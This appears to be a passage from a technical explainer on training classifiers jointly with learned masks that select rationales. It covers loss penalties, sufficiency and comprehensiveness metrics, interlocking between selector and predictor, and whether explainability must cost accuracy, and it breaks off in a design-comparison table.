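# Accuracy and explanation quality in classifiers trained jointly with a learned mask

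## What it means to train a classifier and a mask together

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a review positive or negative, or match a scan to one of several diagnoses. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a label and its probability but don't show which words or pixels produced the label. One way to show this is to add a second network that produces a mask, which keeps a small part of each input and blanks out the rest, and to train both networks in the same run. The part that is kept serves as the explanation of the prediction. In post hoc explanation, by contrast, an analyst probes a finished classifier without changing it. Joint training includes the explanation in the training objective, so it can change the classifier itself, including its accuracy and the features it relies on.

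### From an ordinary classifier to a masked one

An ordinary classifier learns from examples with known labels. For an input x with correct class y, a network with parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside it) outputs a probability for every class. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A probability of 0.95 therefore gives a loss of 0.05, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. Training changes θ in small steps that lower the average loss. The classifier trained this way, without a mask, is the full-input baseline.

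Joint training adds a selector. Suppose the input is the ten-word review "Superb acting throughout, a moving story and a wonderful score", and its label is positive. The selector, which has its own parameters φ, reads all ten words and produces the mask m, one value per word: here (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Inside the network each word is a list of numbers. The system multiplies each list by its mask value, which leaves the first three words intact and turns the other seven into zeros. The predictor, the network that outputs the label, receives only "superb acting throughout" and gives the positive class a probability of, say, 0.90. Those three words are the rationale. The loss on this prediction then adjusts both networks, so that the predictor gets better at classifying fragments and the selector gets better at keeping fragments that the predictor can classify. (A hard choice between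 0 and 1 has no slope for the usual training method to follow, so designers sample masks or allow values in between.)

The idea predates its neural version. In *A Joint Model of Text and Aspect Ratings for Sentiment Summarization*, Titov and McDonald (2008) trained a statistical model on 10,000 hotel reviews whose writers had rated service, location and rooms from 1 to 5. The model sorted the words of each review into topics, tied a topic to each rated aspect, and used the words in that topic to help predict the aspect's rating. The ratings were the only labels, but the model also learned which parts of a review discussed which aspect. On 779 hand-labelled sentences, it reached an average precision of 75.8% for service and 85.5% for location, compared with 80.8% and 94.0% for classifiers trained on labelled sentences. The model also used a score computed from the whole review, so its predictions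 did not depend only on the selected words.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two neural networks together, one to select words from a text and one to make a prediction from only those words. The selection, called a rationale, had to be short and sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the full text. On beer reviews, with 14% of the text selected, 96.3% of the words selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance. A baseline that selected words by attention weight (the weight a network places on each word when it combines them) reached 80.6% at about the same length. Lei and colleagues called the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder"; other papers call them the "explainer" and the "end-task predictor".

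### The loss

In its general form, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid m \odot x) + \lambda R(m), \qquad m = g_\phi(x)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, except that the predictor receives m ⊙ x, the input multiplied element by element by the mask. The selector is the function g with parameters φ. The penalty R(m) grows as the mask becomes less desirable, and the weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss. If the selector samples its masks, training minimises the average total loss over those samples.

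The simplest penalty is the size of the mask. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses it in one of its baselines. Lei and colleagues penalised both the number of selected words and the number of places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, with a separate weight for each. The switching penalty favours phrases over scattered words. In the review, selecting "superb acting throughout" gives a mask of size 3 with one switch, while selecting "superb", "moving" and "wonderful" would give a mask of the same size with five switches.

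An example with made-up probabilities shows what λ does. Let R(m) be the share of words kept, and suppose the selector must keep the whole review, its first three words or nothing. When the selector keeps nothing, the predictor gives each class a probability of 0.5.

| Words kept | Probability of positive | Classification loss | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
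| All ten | 0.95 | 0.05 | **0.05** | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| First three | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.26** | 1.61 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | **0.69** |

At λ = 0 the full review has the lowest loss, and the explanation is worthless because it marks everything. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) note in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that without a penalty, nothing stops the selector from keeping the whole input, and the system becomes a standard text classifier. The same happens with images. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained a mask generator and a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Without the term that rewards sparse masks, the masks became almost uniformly white, keeping nearly every pixel, and accuracy was 74.92% with or without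 the mask.

If λ is very large, the empty mask gives the lowest total loss. The predictor then receives the same blank input every time and can do no better than guess the most common class. In the toy example, this happens when λ is above about 2, and the three-word mask has the lowest loss only when λ is between about 0.08 and 2. Real masks can also become too small without becoming empty. Paranjape and colleagues tried a size penalty that switched off once the mask fell below a target size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the resulting masks still kept only 4% of the sentences when the target was 20%. Methods of setting λ try to avoid values that are too small or too large.

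### Three accuracies

A jointly trained system has more than one accuracy, and papers often mix them up. Masked accuracy is the predictor's accuracy when it receives only what the mask keeps. Unmasked accuracy is the same predictor's accuracy on the whole input. The full-input baseline is the accuracy of a different model, trained without any mask. On CIFAR-100, Formby and colleagues report 67.04% masked, 73.81% unmasked and 75.47% for the baseline. Joint training therefore lowered accuracy by 1.66 points even when the classifier saw the whole image, and withholding pixels lowered it by another 6.77. Quoting only the unmasked accuracy leaves out most of the loss, because the mask explains the masked predictions, whose accuracy is 8.43 points below the baseline.

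Not every design supports all three numbers. Formby and colleagues train their classifier on both masked and unmasked copies of each image. Lei and colleagues train their predictor on rationales alone, so a complete review would be a kind of input it was not trained on. The appropriate comparison for their design is between masked accuracy and the accuracy of a separately trained baseline.

Some tables also report results for a model trained and tested on the sentences that human annotators marked as evidence. In Paranjape and colleagues' experiments on BoolQ, such a model scored 85.9, against 65.6 for the model given the full passage. The higher score is an upper bound on what good selection could bring, and no deployed system can count on it because nobody marks the evidence in new inputs.

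### Measures of explanation quality

The selection rate is the share of the input that the mask keeps, which is 30% for the review. It doesn't measure quality on its own, but the other measures are hard to interpret without it, because a mask that keeps everything is trivially sufficient.

Two measures test faithfulness by changing the input and querying the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, gave them the form that many later papers use. Write r for the rationale, x∖r for the input without it, and ŷ for the class that the model predicts from the full input:

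$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)$$

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the kept words alone should support the prediction almost as well as the full text. It also has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing those words should weaken the prediction. Either score can be negative, and a negative comprehensiveness score means that the model's confidence in its prediction rose when the kept words were removed.

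Suppose the predictor gives the positive class a probability of 0.95 on the full review, 0.90 on the words the mask keeps, "superb acting throughout", and 0.91 on the remainder, "a moving story and a wonderful score". Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, which is very good. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04, which is poor. Both numbers are right because the review contains three pieces of positive evidence and the mask keeps only one. The general loss does not discourage this because it does not include the prediction on the discarded words.

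Overlap with human annotation measures plausibility. For masks of zeros and ones, precision is the share of kept words that annotators also marked, recall is the share of marked words that the mask kept, and token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. DeYoung and colleagues also compare whole spans, counting a predicted span as a match if its overlap with a human span, divided by the union of the two, exceeds 0.5. For graded scores, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when human-marked words rank near the top.

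Now let an annotator, asked for evidence that is enough to justify the label, mark "superb acting throughout" and stop there. Compare the original mask with one that keeps the three adjectives:

| Measure | "superb acting throughout" | "superb", "moving", "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| Probability from kept words | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Probability from the rest | 0.91 | 0.55 |
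| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Token F1 against the annotator | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The phrase agrees perfectly with the annotator but misses most of what drives the prediction, while the adjectives do the reverse. The adjectives have a classification loss about 0.03 lower but four more switches, so a penalty above roughly 0.008 per switch gives the phrase the lower total loss.

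The same reversal occurs in real data. DeYoung and colleagues took one classifier trained on movie reviews and ranked the words in several ways, including by attention weights and by LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses on altered copies of the input. Attention weights agreed better with human annotators, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417, compared with 0.280 for LIME. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.187 to 0.129. The comprehensiveness scores are averages over removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so they don't depend on a single cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues also published scores for a random ranking, a practice worth copying. On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, attention did worse than chance, with a sufficiency of 0.583 compared with 0.487 for random order (lower is better).

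Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, applied two post hoc methods to a classifier of European Court of Human Rights cases. The rationales scored well on faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give, though the expert comparison covered only ten cases. Their sufficiency score is higher for better rationales, the opposite of ERASER's, so comparing sufficiency across papers requires checking which direction each uses. They rescale the score so that a blank input gets 0 and a rationale that loses no confidence gets 1. On that scale, "superb acting throughout" scores (0.45 − 0.05) / 0.45 = 0.89, where 0.45 is the drop in confidence from the full review to a blank one.

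An explanation can be correct about a model and still agree poorly with people. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road would be correct about the model but would score poorly against a human-drawn box around the car. They propose two curves that do not rely on human judgement. For the deletion curve, the evaluator removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion curve, the evaluator restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

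These curves require a ranking of pixels, so they suit graded masks better than binary ones, which sort pixels into only two groups. The curves also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value but started insertion from a blurred copy, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. Formby and colleagues fill with noise matched to each image's mean and spread, so their areas under the curves are not directly comparable with those in *RISE*. Areas measured under the same protocol are still informative. On CIFAR-100, the insertion area was 61.06% with all of Formby and colleagues' loss terms and 27.35% without the sparsity term. The lower figure reveals the problem with the white masks produced without that term, which accuracy alone would have made look better than they were.

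All the tests that alter the input can mislead when the predictor was trained only on rationales. Such a predictor was not trained on full reviews or on reviews with their most informative words removed, so its probabilities on these inputs may reflect their unfamiliarity as much as the missing evidence. For models that pass only the selected words to the predictor, DeYoung and colleagues did not measure sufficiency or comprehensiveness. They called these models inherently faithful because the predictor received nothing else. This guarantees which words the predictor received, but it doesn't explain why the selector, which read the full text, kept them.

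### Masks from labels and masks from people

Lei and colleagues, like Bastings and colleagues, train the selector on class labels or ratings alone and use human annotations only to test it. Other systems train the mask directly on annotations. Paranjape and colleagues, for example, replaced their sparsity term with one that raises the selector's probability on the sentences people had marked. With such marks on 25% of the training examples, the score on FEVER, a fact-checking task, rose from 84.7 to 88.8, close to the full-input model's 89.5, but the score on BoolQ fell from 65.2 to 63.4. Once a selector has trained on human marks, its agreement with people shows that it learned to imitate them, but is little evidence of what the predictor needs.

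Human masks can also guide a classifier that has no selector. In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) trained networks to spot faulty bottles and added a loss that penalized mismatch between the network's internal activation map and a hand-drawn outline of the defect. The classifier always received the whole image, and the weight on the extra loss stayed at zero for five epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to 0.5. The activation maps located defects significantly better in four of eight settings, with no statistically significant change in classification. The dataset had only 63 real defective images, so a moderate gain or loss in accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

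## Why a mask objective can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it

A mask can lower accuracy because it limits what the predictor receives and because training it can make the predictor learn less well. With unlimited data, perfect training and new inputs that resemble the training data, a mask could at best leave accuracy unchanged. Real classifiers learn from limited data, which often contains cues that don't predict the label on new inputs, so a mask that reduces overfitting or removes those cues can raise accuracy.

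### Lost information

Suppose the mask keeps the same features $x_K$ for every input and removes the rest, $x_R$. A predictor that receives all the features can ignore $x_R$ and match any predictor that uses only $x_K$. Removing $x_R$ therefore cannot lower the best achievable error.

For cross-entropy, the size of the increase has an exact formula. The lowest average loss comes from outputting the true probability of each class given the available features. That lowest loss is the conditional entropy, written H. Removing $x_R$ raises it by

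$$H(y \mid x_K) - H(y \mid x_K, x_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x_K, x_R)}{p(y \mid x_K)}\right] \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same. The best loss is therefore unchanged exactly when the removed features add no information about the label once the kept ones are known. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, prove this as Lemma 4 of the theory behind ALIGN, their system for training a classifier and a mask network together. They also prove the inequality for squared error.

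The condition applies to the removed features as a group. Suppose the label is positive when two coin flips match. Either coin alone is useless for predicting the label, but the two together determine it, so someone testing features one at a time would wrongly conclude that both could be removed.

Accuracy behaves slightly differently. *Pando* (2026), a study of interpretability methods, includes a proof that extra information cannot lower the best achievable accuracy. For two classes, let η be the probability of the positive class given the available features. The best accuracy is then

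$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathbb{E}\left|\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Removing a feature lowers this accuracy only if the feature changes some decisions by moving η across one half. A feature that only makes the predictor more or less confident affects the cross-entropy but not the accuracy.

### Three signals with a price on each

In this example, a label is positive half the time, and three signals each match it 80% of the time, with independent errors. The total loss is the log loss plus λ for each signal that a fixed mask keeps. The table gives the lowest achievable log loss in nats (natural-log units), the accuracy, and the total loss at four values of λ.

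| Signals kept | Log loss | Accuracy | Total, λ = 0.05 | Total, λ = 0.11 | Total, λ = 0.15 | Total, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | **0.693** |
| 1 | 0.500 | 80% | 0.550 | 0.610 | **0.650** | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.374 | 80% | 0.474 | **0.594** | 0.674 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 0.282 | 89.6% | **0.432** | 0.612 | 0.732 | 1.032 |

The first signal lowers the log loss by 0.193, the second by a further 0.126 and the third by a further 0.092. A signal is worth keeping when it lowers the loss by more than λ. The optimum therefore keeps all three signals when λ is below 0.092, two when it is between 0.092 and 0.126, one when it is between 0.126 and 0.193, and none when it is above 0.193.

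Accuracy falls in steps as λ rises. It drops from 89.6% to 80% at λ = 0.092, stays there while λ doubles and the mask shrinks from two signals to one, then drops to 50% at λ = 0.193. A designer who raised λ along the plateau and watched only accuracy would get no warning of the second drop. With hundreds of words or pixels of unequal value, the steps are smaller and the curve looks smoother, but a flat stretch is still no evidence that raising λ further is safe.

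The plateau exists because a second signal never gives a reason to change the decision. If it agrees with the first, the decision stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two cancel and leave the predictor at chance. The first two signals disagree on 32% of inputs, where the third breaks the tie and raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. This accounts for the whole gain of 9.6 points.

A real loss of accuracy can also be concentrated in uncertain cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares interpretable rules with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, for decisions about donor kidneys. The rules were 0.014 less accurate overall. They lost essentially no accuracy on decisions with two certifications, and most of the extra error came from decisions with only one. The study tested rules rather than masks, but a mask objective that lowers average accuracy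 by one or two points may likewise lower it much more on hard inputs.

The penalty weight λ is measured in units of loss, not accuracy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes λ as the error one would accept to make a model one term smaller, so λ = 0.01 means accepting a drop of one percentage point in training accuracy for each term removed. This holds for an objective that counts misclassified examples, as Rudin's does. Under that objective, the three-signal problem has different thresholds. The optimum keeps three signals for λ below 0.048, one for λ between 0.048 and 0.30, and none for λ above 0.30, but never two. Neural networks train on cross-entropy, for which a given λ does not correspond to a fixed change in accuracy.

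All these figures rest on the assumption that the choice of mask carries no information about the label. A fixed mask meets this assumption, but a learned selector may not, because it reads the whole input before choosing. Suppose the selector reads all three signals and keeps one that agrees with the majority. The predictor then reaches 89.6% accuracy by following that one signal, although any fixed choice of one signal gives 80%. The extra accuracy comes from the choice itself, which is a form of the encoding failure that a later section covers. Masked accuracy still cannot exceed the best accuracy possible on the full input, because the masked input is computed from the full input.

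### Noisy and conflicting gradients

Lost information cannot explain every drop in accuracy: Formby and colleagues' jointly trained classifier was 1.66 points below the baseline even on whole images.

One possible reason is noise in the gradient, which training uses to adjust the model's weights. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) express the prediction of a system with random masks as an average over every possible mask. A ten-word review has 1,024 possible masks, and a 200-word review has about 10⁶⁰. No computer can add up that many terms, so training estimates the gradient from a few sampled masks, which makes it noisy.

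The three-signal problem shows how noisy estimates from such samples can be. Suppose only the first signal is available and the selector keeps it with probability 0.5. The true slope of the expected loss with respect to that probability is 0.500 − 0.693 = −0.193, so the selector should keep the signal more often. The standard estimate, called a policy gradient, uses only the loss on the sampled mask and divides it by the probability of that choice. It gives +1.00 when the sample keeps the signal and −1.39 when it drops the signal. The average is correct, but half of the estimates have the wrong sign, and all are more than five times too large in magnitude. Subtracting a typical loss before dividing removes most of the noise in this small problem. In a long text, the loss also varies with which other words the sample kept, so much of the noise remains.

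Gradients can also conflict. Suppose the classification loss and a mask term act on the same weights, with gradients $g_c$ and $g_m$. A small training step of size s changes the classification loss by approximately

$$-s\left(\lVert g_c \rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_c \cdot g_m\right)$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, $g_c \cdot g_m$ is negative and the mask term slows the classifier's progress. With $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_m = (-0.5, 1)$, the product is −0.5. Setting λ = 1 halves the improvement in classification loss, and any λ above 2 makes that loss rise. Training settles where $g_c = -\lambda g_m$. Unless both gradients are zero there, the classification loss could still fall, but more training will not lower it.

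A penalty on mask size directly affects the classifier's weights only if the classifier shares layers with the mask network. Hong and colleagues keep the two networks separate, but their classifier's loss includes a penalty for mismatch between the mask and a map of the regions the classifier relies on. They train the classifier alone for 200 iterations before introducing the mask network, then update the two in turn. Each network stays fixed while the other is updated, but the mismatch penalty still acts on the same weights as the classification loss.

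### Interlocking

Joint training can also fail because each network adapts to the other's mistakes. Yu and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. In their example, the selector must pick one of two sentences in a text. The first is better evidence, but a poor start leads the selector to pick the second, so the predictor trains only on second sentences. If the selector then switches to the first sentence, the predictor does badly because it has not been trained on such input. The loss rises, and training pushes the selector back to the second sentence.

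Yu and colleagues illustrate the trap with a table of payoffs, shown here as losses:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1, but neither network can improve on the outcome with a loss of 2 by changing alone. Nor does it help to let the predictor readjust after each small change in the selector. Let q be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1, and suppose that the predictor can only be one of the two in the table. The better of them has an expected loss of

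$$\min(20 - 19q,\; 2 + 8q)$$

The loss is 2 at q = 0, rises to 7.3 at q = 2/3 and falls to 1 at q = 1, where q is the fraction of the time the selector picks the better sentence. A selector that picks the better sentence less than two thirds of the time can therefore lower its loss by picking it even less often.

The general proof is similar. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is an average over selections weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. The loss under the best predictor is the minimum of many such linear functions, so it is concave, meaning that it never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Gradient descent on a concave function tends to end at a corner, and several corners can be local minima. The depth of these minima depends on how much difficulty the predictor has in handling both kinds of selection. If a predictor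 handled either sentence equally well, whatever the mix in its training, the hump in the loss would become a straight slope towards the better sentence.

Yu and colleagues deliberately caused interlocking in models trained on beer reviews. A review's first sentence usually describes appearance, so it is poor evidence for aroma or palate (the feel of the beer in the mouth). They trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs and then trained both networks together. The table compares their version of Lei and colleagues' method with their remedy, A2R, on accuracy and token F1.

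| Task and starting condition | Accuracy, Lei and colleagues' method | F1, Lei and colleagues' method | Accuracy, A2R | F1, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, ordinary start | 84.2 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 70.0 |
| Aroma, 10 epochs on first sentences | 82.6 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma, 20 epochs on first sentences | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, ordinary start | 83.8 | 51.0 | 84.0 | 58.0 |
| Palate, 10 epochs on first sentences | 77.3 | 5.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 |
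| Palate, 20 epochs on first sentences | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 |

When the selector picks the wrong text, accuracy falls much less than F1. After 20 epochs on first sentences, Lei and colleagues' method lost about 7 points of accuracy and 55 points of F1 on aroma. A review's ratings for different aspects tend to agree, so even a sentence about the wrong aspect predicts the rating fairly well. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues started each review with a punctuation mark that matched the label 80% of the time. The selector for aroma then chose the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews and F1 fell to 3.4, while accuracy was 83.3%, less than a point below ordinary training.

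A2R adds a second predictor, which receives the whole text with each part weighted by the selector's attention. The same weights determine which parts the hard mask keeps. The selector learns from the second predictor's loss, so it gets useful feedback about every part with a weight above zero, including those that the hard mask drops. A further loss term penalises disagreement between the two predictors. After training, the system discards the second predictor and uses only the one that receives the masked text.

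The second predictor helps training but is unsuitable as an explanation, in both cases because it can recover a word that has been scaled down by a small positive weight. Yu and colleagues use this property to prove that, for a sufficiently powerful predictor and ordinary word representations, the predictor's loss is convex, the shape that gradient descent handles best. The same property means that a word with a small weight can still influence the prediction, and only a weight of zero guarantees that it had no influence.

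A2R failed on the palate task when the predictor had been pretrained for 20 epochs on first sentences. Yu and colleagues then removed the disagreement term, so that the selector trained only on soft attention, but F1 was still only 2.2. They suggest that the long pretraining had left the predictor with gradients too small to learn from, a problem separate from interlocking. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) adds that A2R cannot guarantee escape from interlocking and introduces another weight to tune. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that the earlier remedies all only reduce the problem. They train the selector and the predictor separately and find the selector by genetic search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates in a population instead of following a gradient.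 Their system outperformed several joint methods on one synthetic and one real benchmark.

### How accuracy can rise

The lost-information inequality compares the best possible predictors, but a real predictor learns from a finite sample and partly fits chance patterns in it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat a demand for interpretability as a restriction from a set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ to a smaller set $\mathcal{H}_I$, and split the error of a trained classifier into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the set, and the estimation error is the extra error from choosing a classifier on limited data. Restricting the set cannot lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error. Accuracy rises if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error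 rises.

Which effect is larger depends on the amount of data. In standard bounds, the estimation error shrinks like $\sqrt{C/m}$, where C is the capacity of the set (roughly, how many different patterns its classifiers can fit) and m is the number of training examples. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimation error equals this expression, and that a mask cuts C from 1,000 to 100 but raises the approximation error by 0.05. With 10,000 examples, the estimation error falls from 0.316 to 0.100, so the total error falls by 0.166. With a million examples, the estimation error falls only from 0.032 to 0.010, so the total error rises by 0.028. Gains from reduced overfitting should therefore appear mainly in small datasets and fade as data accumulates.

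Dziugaite and colleagues point out an exception for nearly error-free tasks. When the best classifier in a set makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink much faster, in proportion to C/m. With the same capacities and 100,000 examples, the unrestricted set would have an estimation error of 0.010. If the mask makes some errors unavoidable, it also raises the estimation error to 0.032, because the restricted set returns to the slower rate despite its smaller capacity.

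Accuracy can also rise because the mask removes a misleading feature. Suppose that in the training data, the object in a photograph matches the label 80% of the time and the background matches it 90% of the time. The best classifier on that data follows the background and scores 90%. If the background matches only half the time in later use, that classifier scores 50%, while one restricted to the object scores 80% in both settings. The mask therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points on the original data and raises it by 30 on the new data. This is consistent with the inequality, which applies only within one distribution of data.

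However, the basic objective does not make the selector remove the background. If λ allows only one of the two cues, cross-entropy is lower when the selector keeps the background, because the background predicts the training labels better. The selector can also keep a misleading cue that predicts the labels less well, as it did with the punctuation planted in the beer reviews, which was easier to learn than the right sentences. Training the selector to keep the object instead requires information that the labels lack, such as human outlines or data from several settings.

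Hong and colleagues offer a theory of why a mask objective raises accuracy on changed backgrounds, but part of it fails. Their Lemma 2 bounds the change in squared error between two settings by four times the change in the average prediction, provided that the labels keep the same average square. A counterexample is the photograph example with labels coded as +1 and −1 and a classifier that outputs +1 or −1 according to the background. Its average prediction is zero in both settings, so the bound allows no change in squared error, yet the error rises from 0.4 to 2.0. The simpler argument still holds: a classifier that ignores the background is unaffected when only the background changes.

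Finally, an explanation can improve accuracy by helping people find problems in the data. Rudin describes a project to predict electrical failures in New York City in which different algorithms, applied to the same data, differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable models revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting those improved performance much more than changing the algorithm did. A mask that repeatedly selects a stray punctuation mark could reveal a similar problem. An experiment that trains two models on one fixed dataset will not show this gain, because the gain comes from correcting the data.

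### Whether the trade-off is necessary

*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as contentious. The belief that accurate models must be complex goes back at least to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistics. Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this effect undermines the belief that accuracy requires complexity, because if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

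Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. For a set of models $\mathcal{F}$, a training loss $\hat{L}$ and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{L}(f') + \varepsilon\}$$

The Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is within ε of the best. If the set is large and simple functions can closely approximate the complex ones in it, it also contains simple models. In all 52 datasets that Semenova and colleagues examined, making decision trees deeper or polynomials more complex first lowered the training error and then left it roughly constant.

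The practical evidence is mixed. Rudin's 2018 paper reports that a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. The 2025 essay cites the credit-scoring expert Bruce Hoadley, who found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data, a plateau like the one in the three-signal problem. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews work on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which the best ensemble beat the best transparent model by an average of just under 5% in accuracy, and a study of policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

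Rudin's argument depends on noisy labels, which the input does not fully determine. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise makes complex models generalise poorly, so analysts choose a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class then performs about as well as its best member. Rudin's 2025 essay says the effect may be weaker when labels are not noisy, and gives this as the reason very complex networks dominate in computer vision and language. Most jointly trained masks are for images and text, so the strongest evidence against a trade-off comes from data where masks are least common.

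A mask can remove signals with little loss of accuracy only if they are redundant, and noise alone is not enough. In the three-signal problem, even the best predictor is wrong 10.4% of the time, yet dropping any signal lowers accuracy by 9.6 points because each carries evidence that the others lack. By contrast, a review that praises the acting, the story and the score can lose two of the three and still be clearly positive.

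A masked classifier can be as complex as any other network, provided that it needs few inputs for each prediction, so a mask does not quite require a Rashomon set of simple models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that large networks often reach the same performance with different internal mechanisms, and that training can restrict which of these networks emerges. This makes it plausible that some equally accurate network needs only a small part of each input. It also means that joint training can change the features behind the predictions while leaving accuracy unchanged. For images, Rudin doubts that small masks are the right goal, and writes that sparsity in pixel space does not make sense.

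*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data as a quick check. If they perform similarly, a simple and accurate model probably exists. The check is useful for tabular data with meaningful columns. On images, where deep networks far outperform simple methods, it would suggest a small Rashomon set, but it would not show whether a deep network could stay accurate with half the pixels.

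Training may not find a good model even when one exists. Interlocking is one example, since the better sentence was available all along. Dziugaite and colleagues give another from logic. A rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold, is easy to read, but under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can learn it in that form. Rewriting it as a single long list of conditions, each about three variables, makes learning feasible. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the rewritten rule draws on up to 64,000 conditions, and few people could read it.

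The framework of Dziugaite and colleagues is also an imperfect fit for masks. It assumes that masked classifiers are a subset of the unrestricted ones. But a selector is an extra network, so a system with a weak predictor and a powerful selector may represent functions that the predictor alone could not. Such a system can beat its full-input baseline simply by being larger, so a fair baseline should have a similar total size. In the framework, a whole classifier is also either interpretable or not, regardless of the training sample, whereas masks explain individual predictions and their penalties are calculated on the training sample. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave sample-dependent restrictions as an open problem.

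These objections affect how widely each argument applies, but the two positions are compatible. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the Rashomon result as the case in which the restriction adds little approximation error. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. A trade-off is therefore unavoidable only for some combinations of task, mask size and tolerance. In the three-signal problem, if the mask may keep only two signals, there is a trade-off when the tolerance is 5 points of accuracy but not when it is 10.

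The tolerance should reflect the consequences of errors. In the kidney study, the gap of 0.014 in accuracy accompanied a 9.1% rise in the average cost of decisions. A curve of accuracy against λ also doesn't establish a general trade-off between accuracy and mask size. Rudin warns that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse, and raising λ removes parts of the input in much the same way. The curve shows the effect of smaller masks for one design and one training method, and a different selector or a better starting point for training may give a different curve.

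## Choosing how the mask is tied to the classifier

A mask can only lower an accuracy that depends on it, so the first design decision is what the predictor receives and which networks train. Four designs are common:

| Design | Input used for the final prediction | Networks that train | Accuracy at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked input only | Masked | Selector and predictor | Masked accuracy |
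| Masked and full input | Either | Selector and predictor | Masked and unmasked accuracy |
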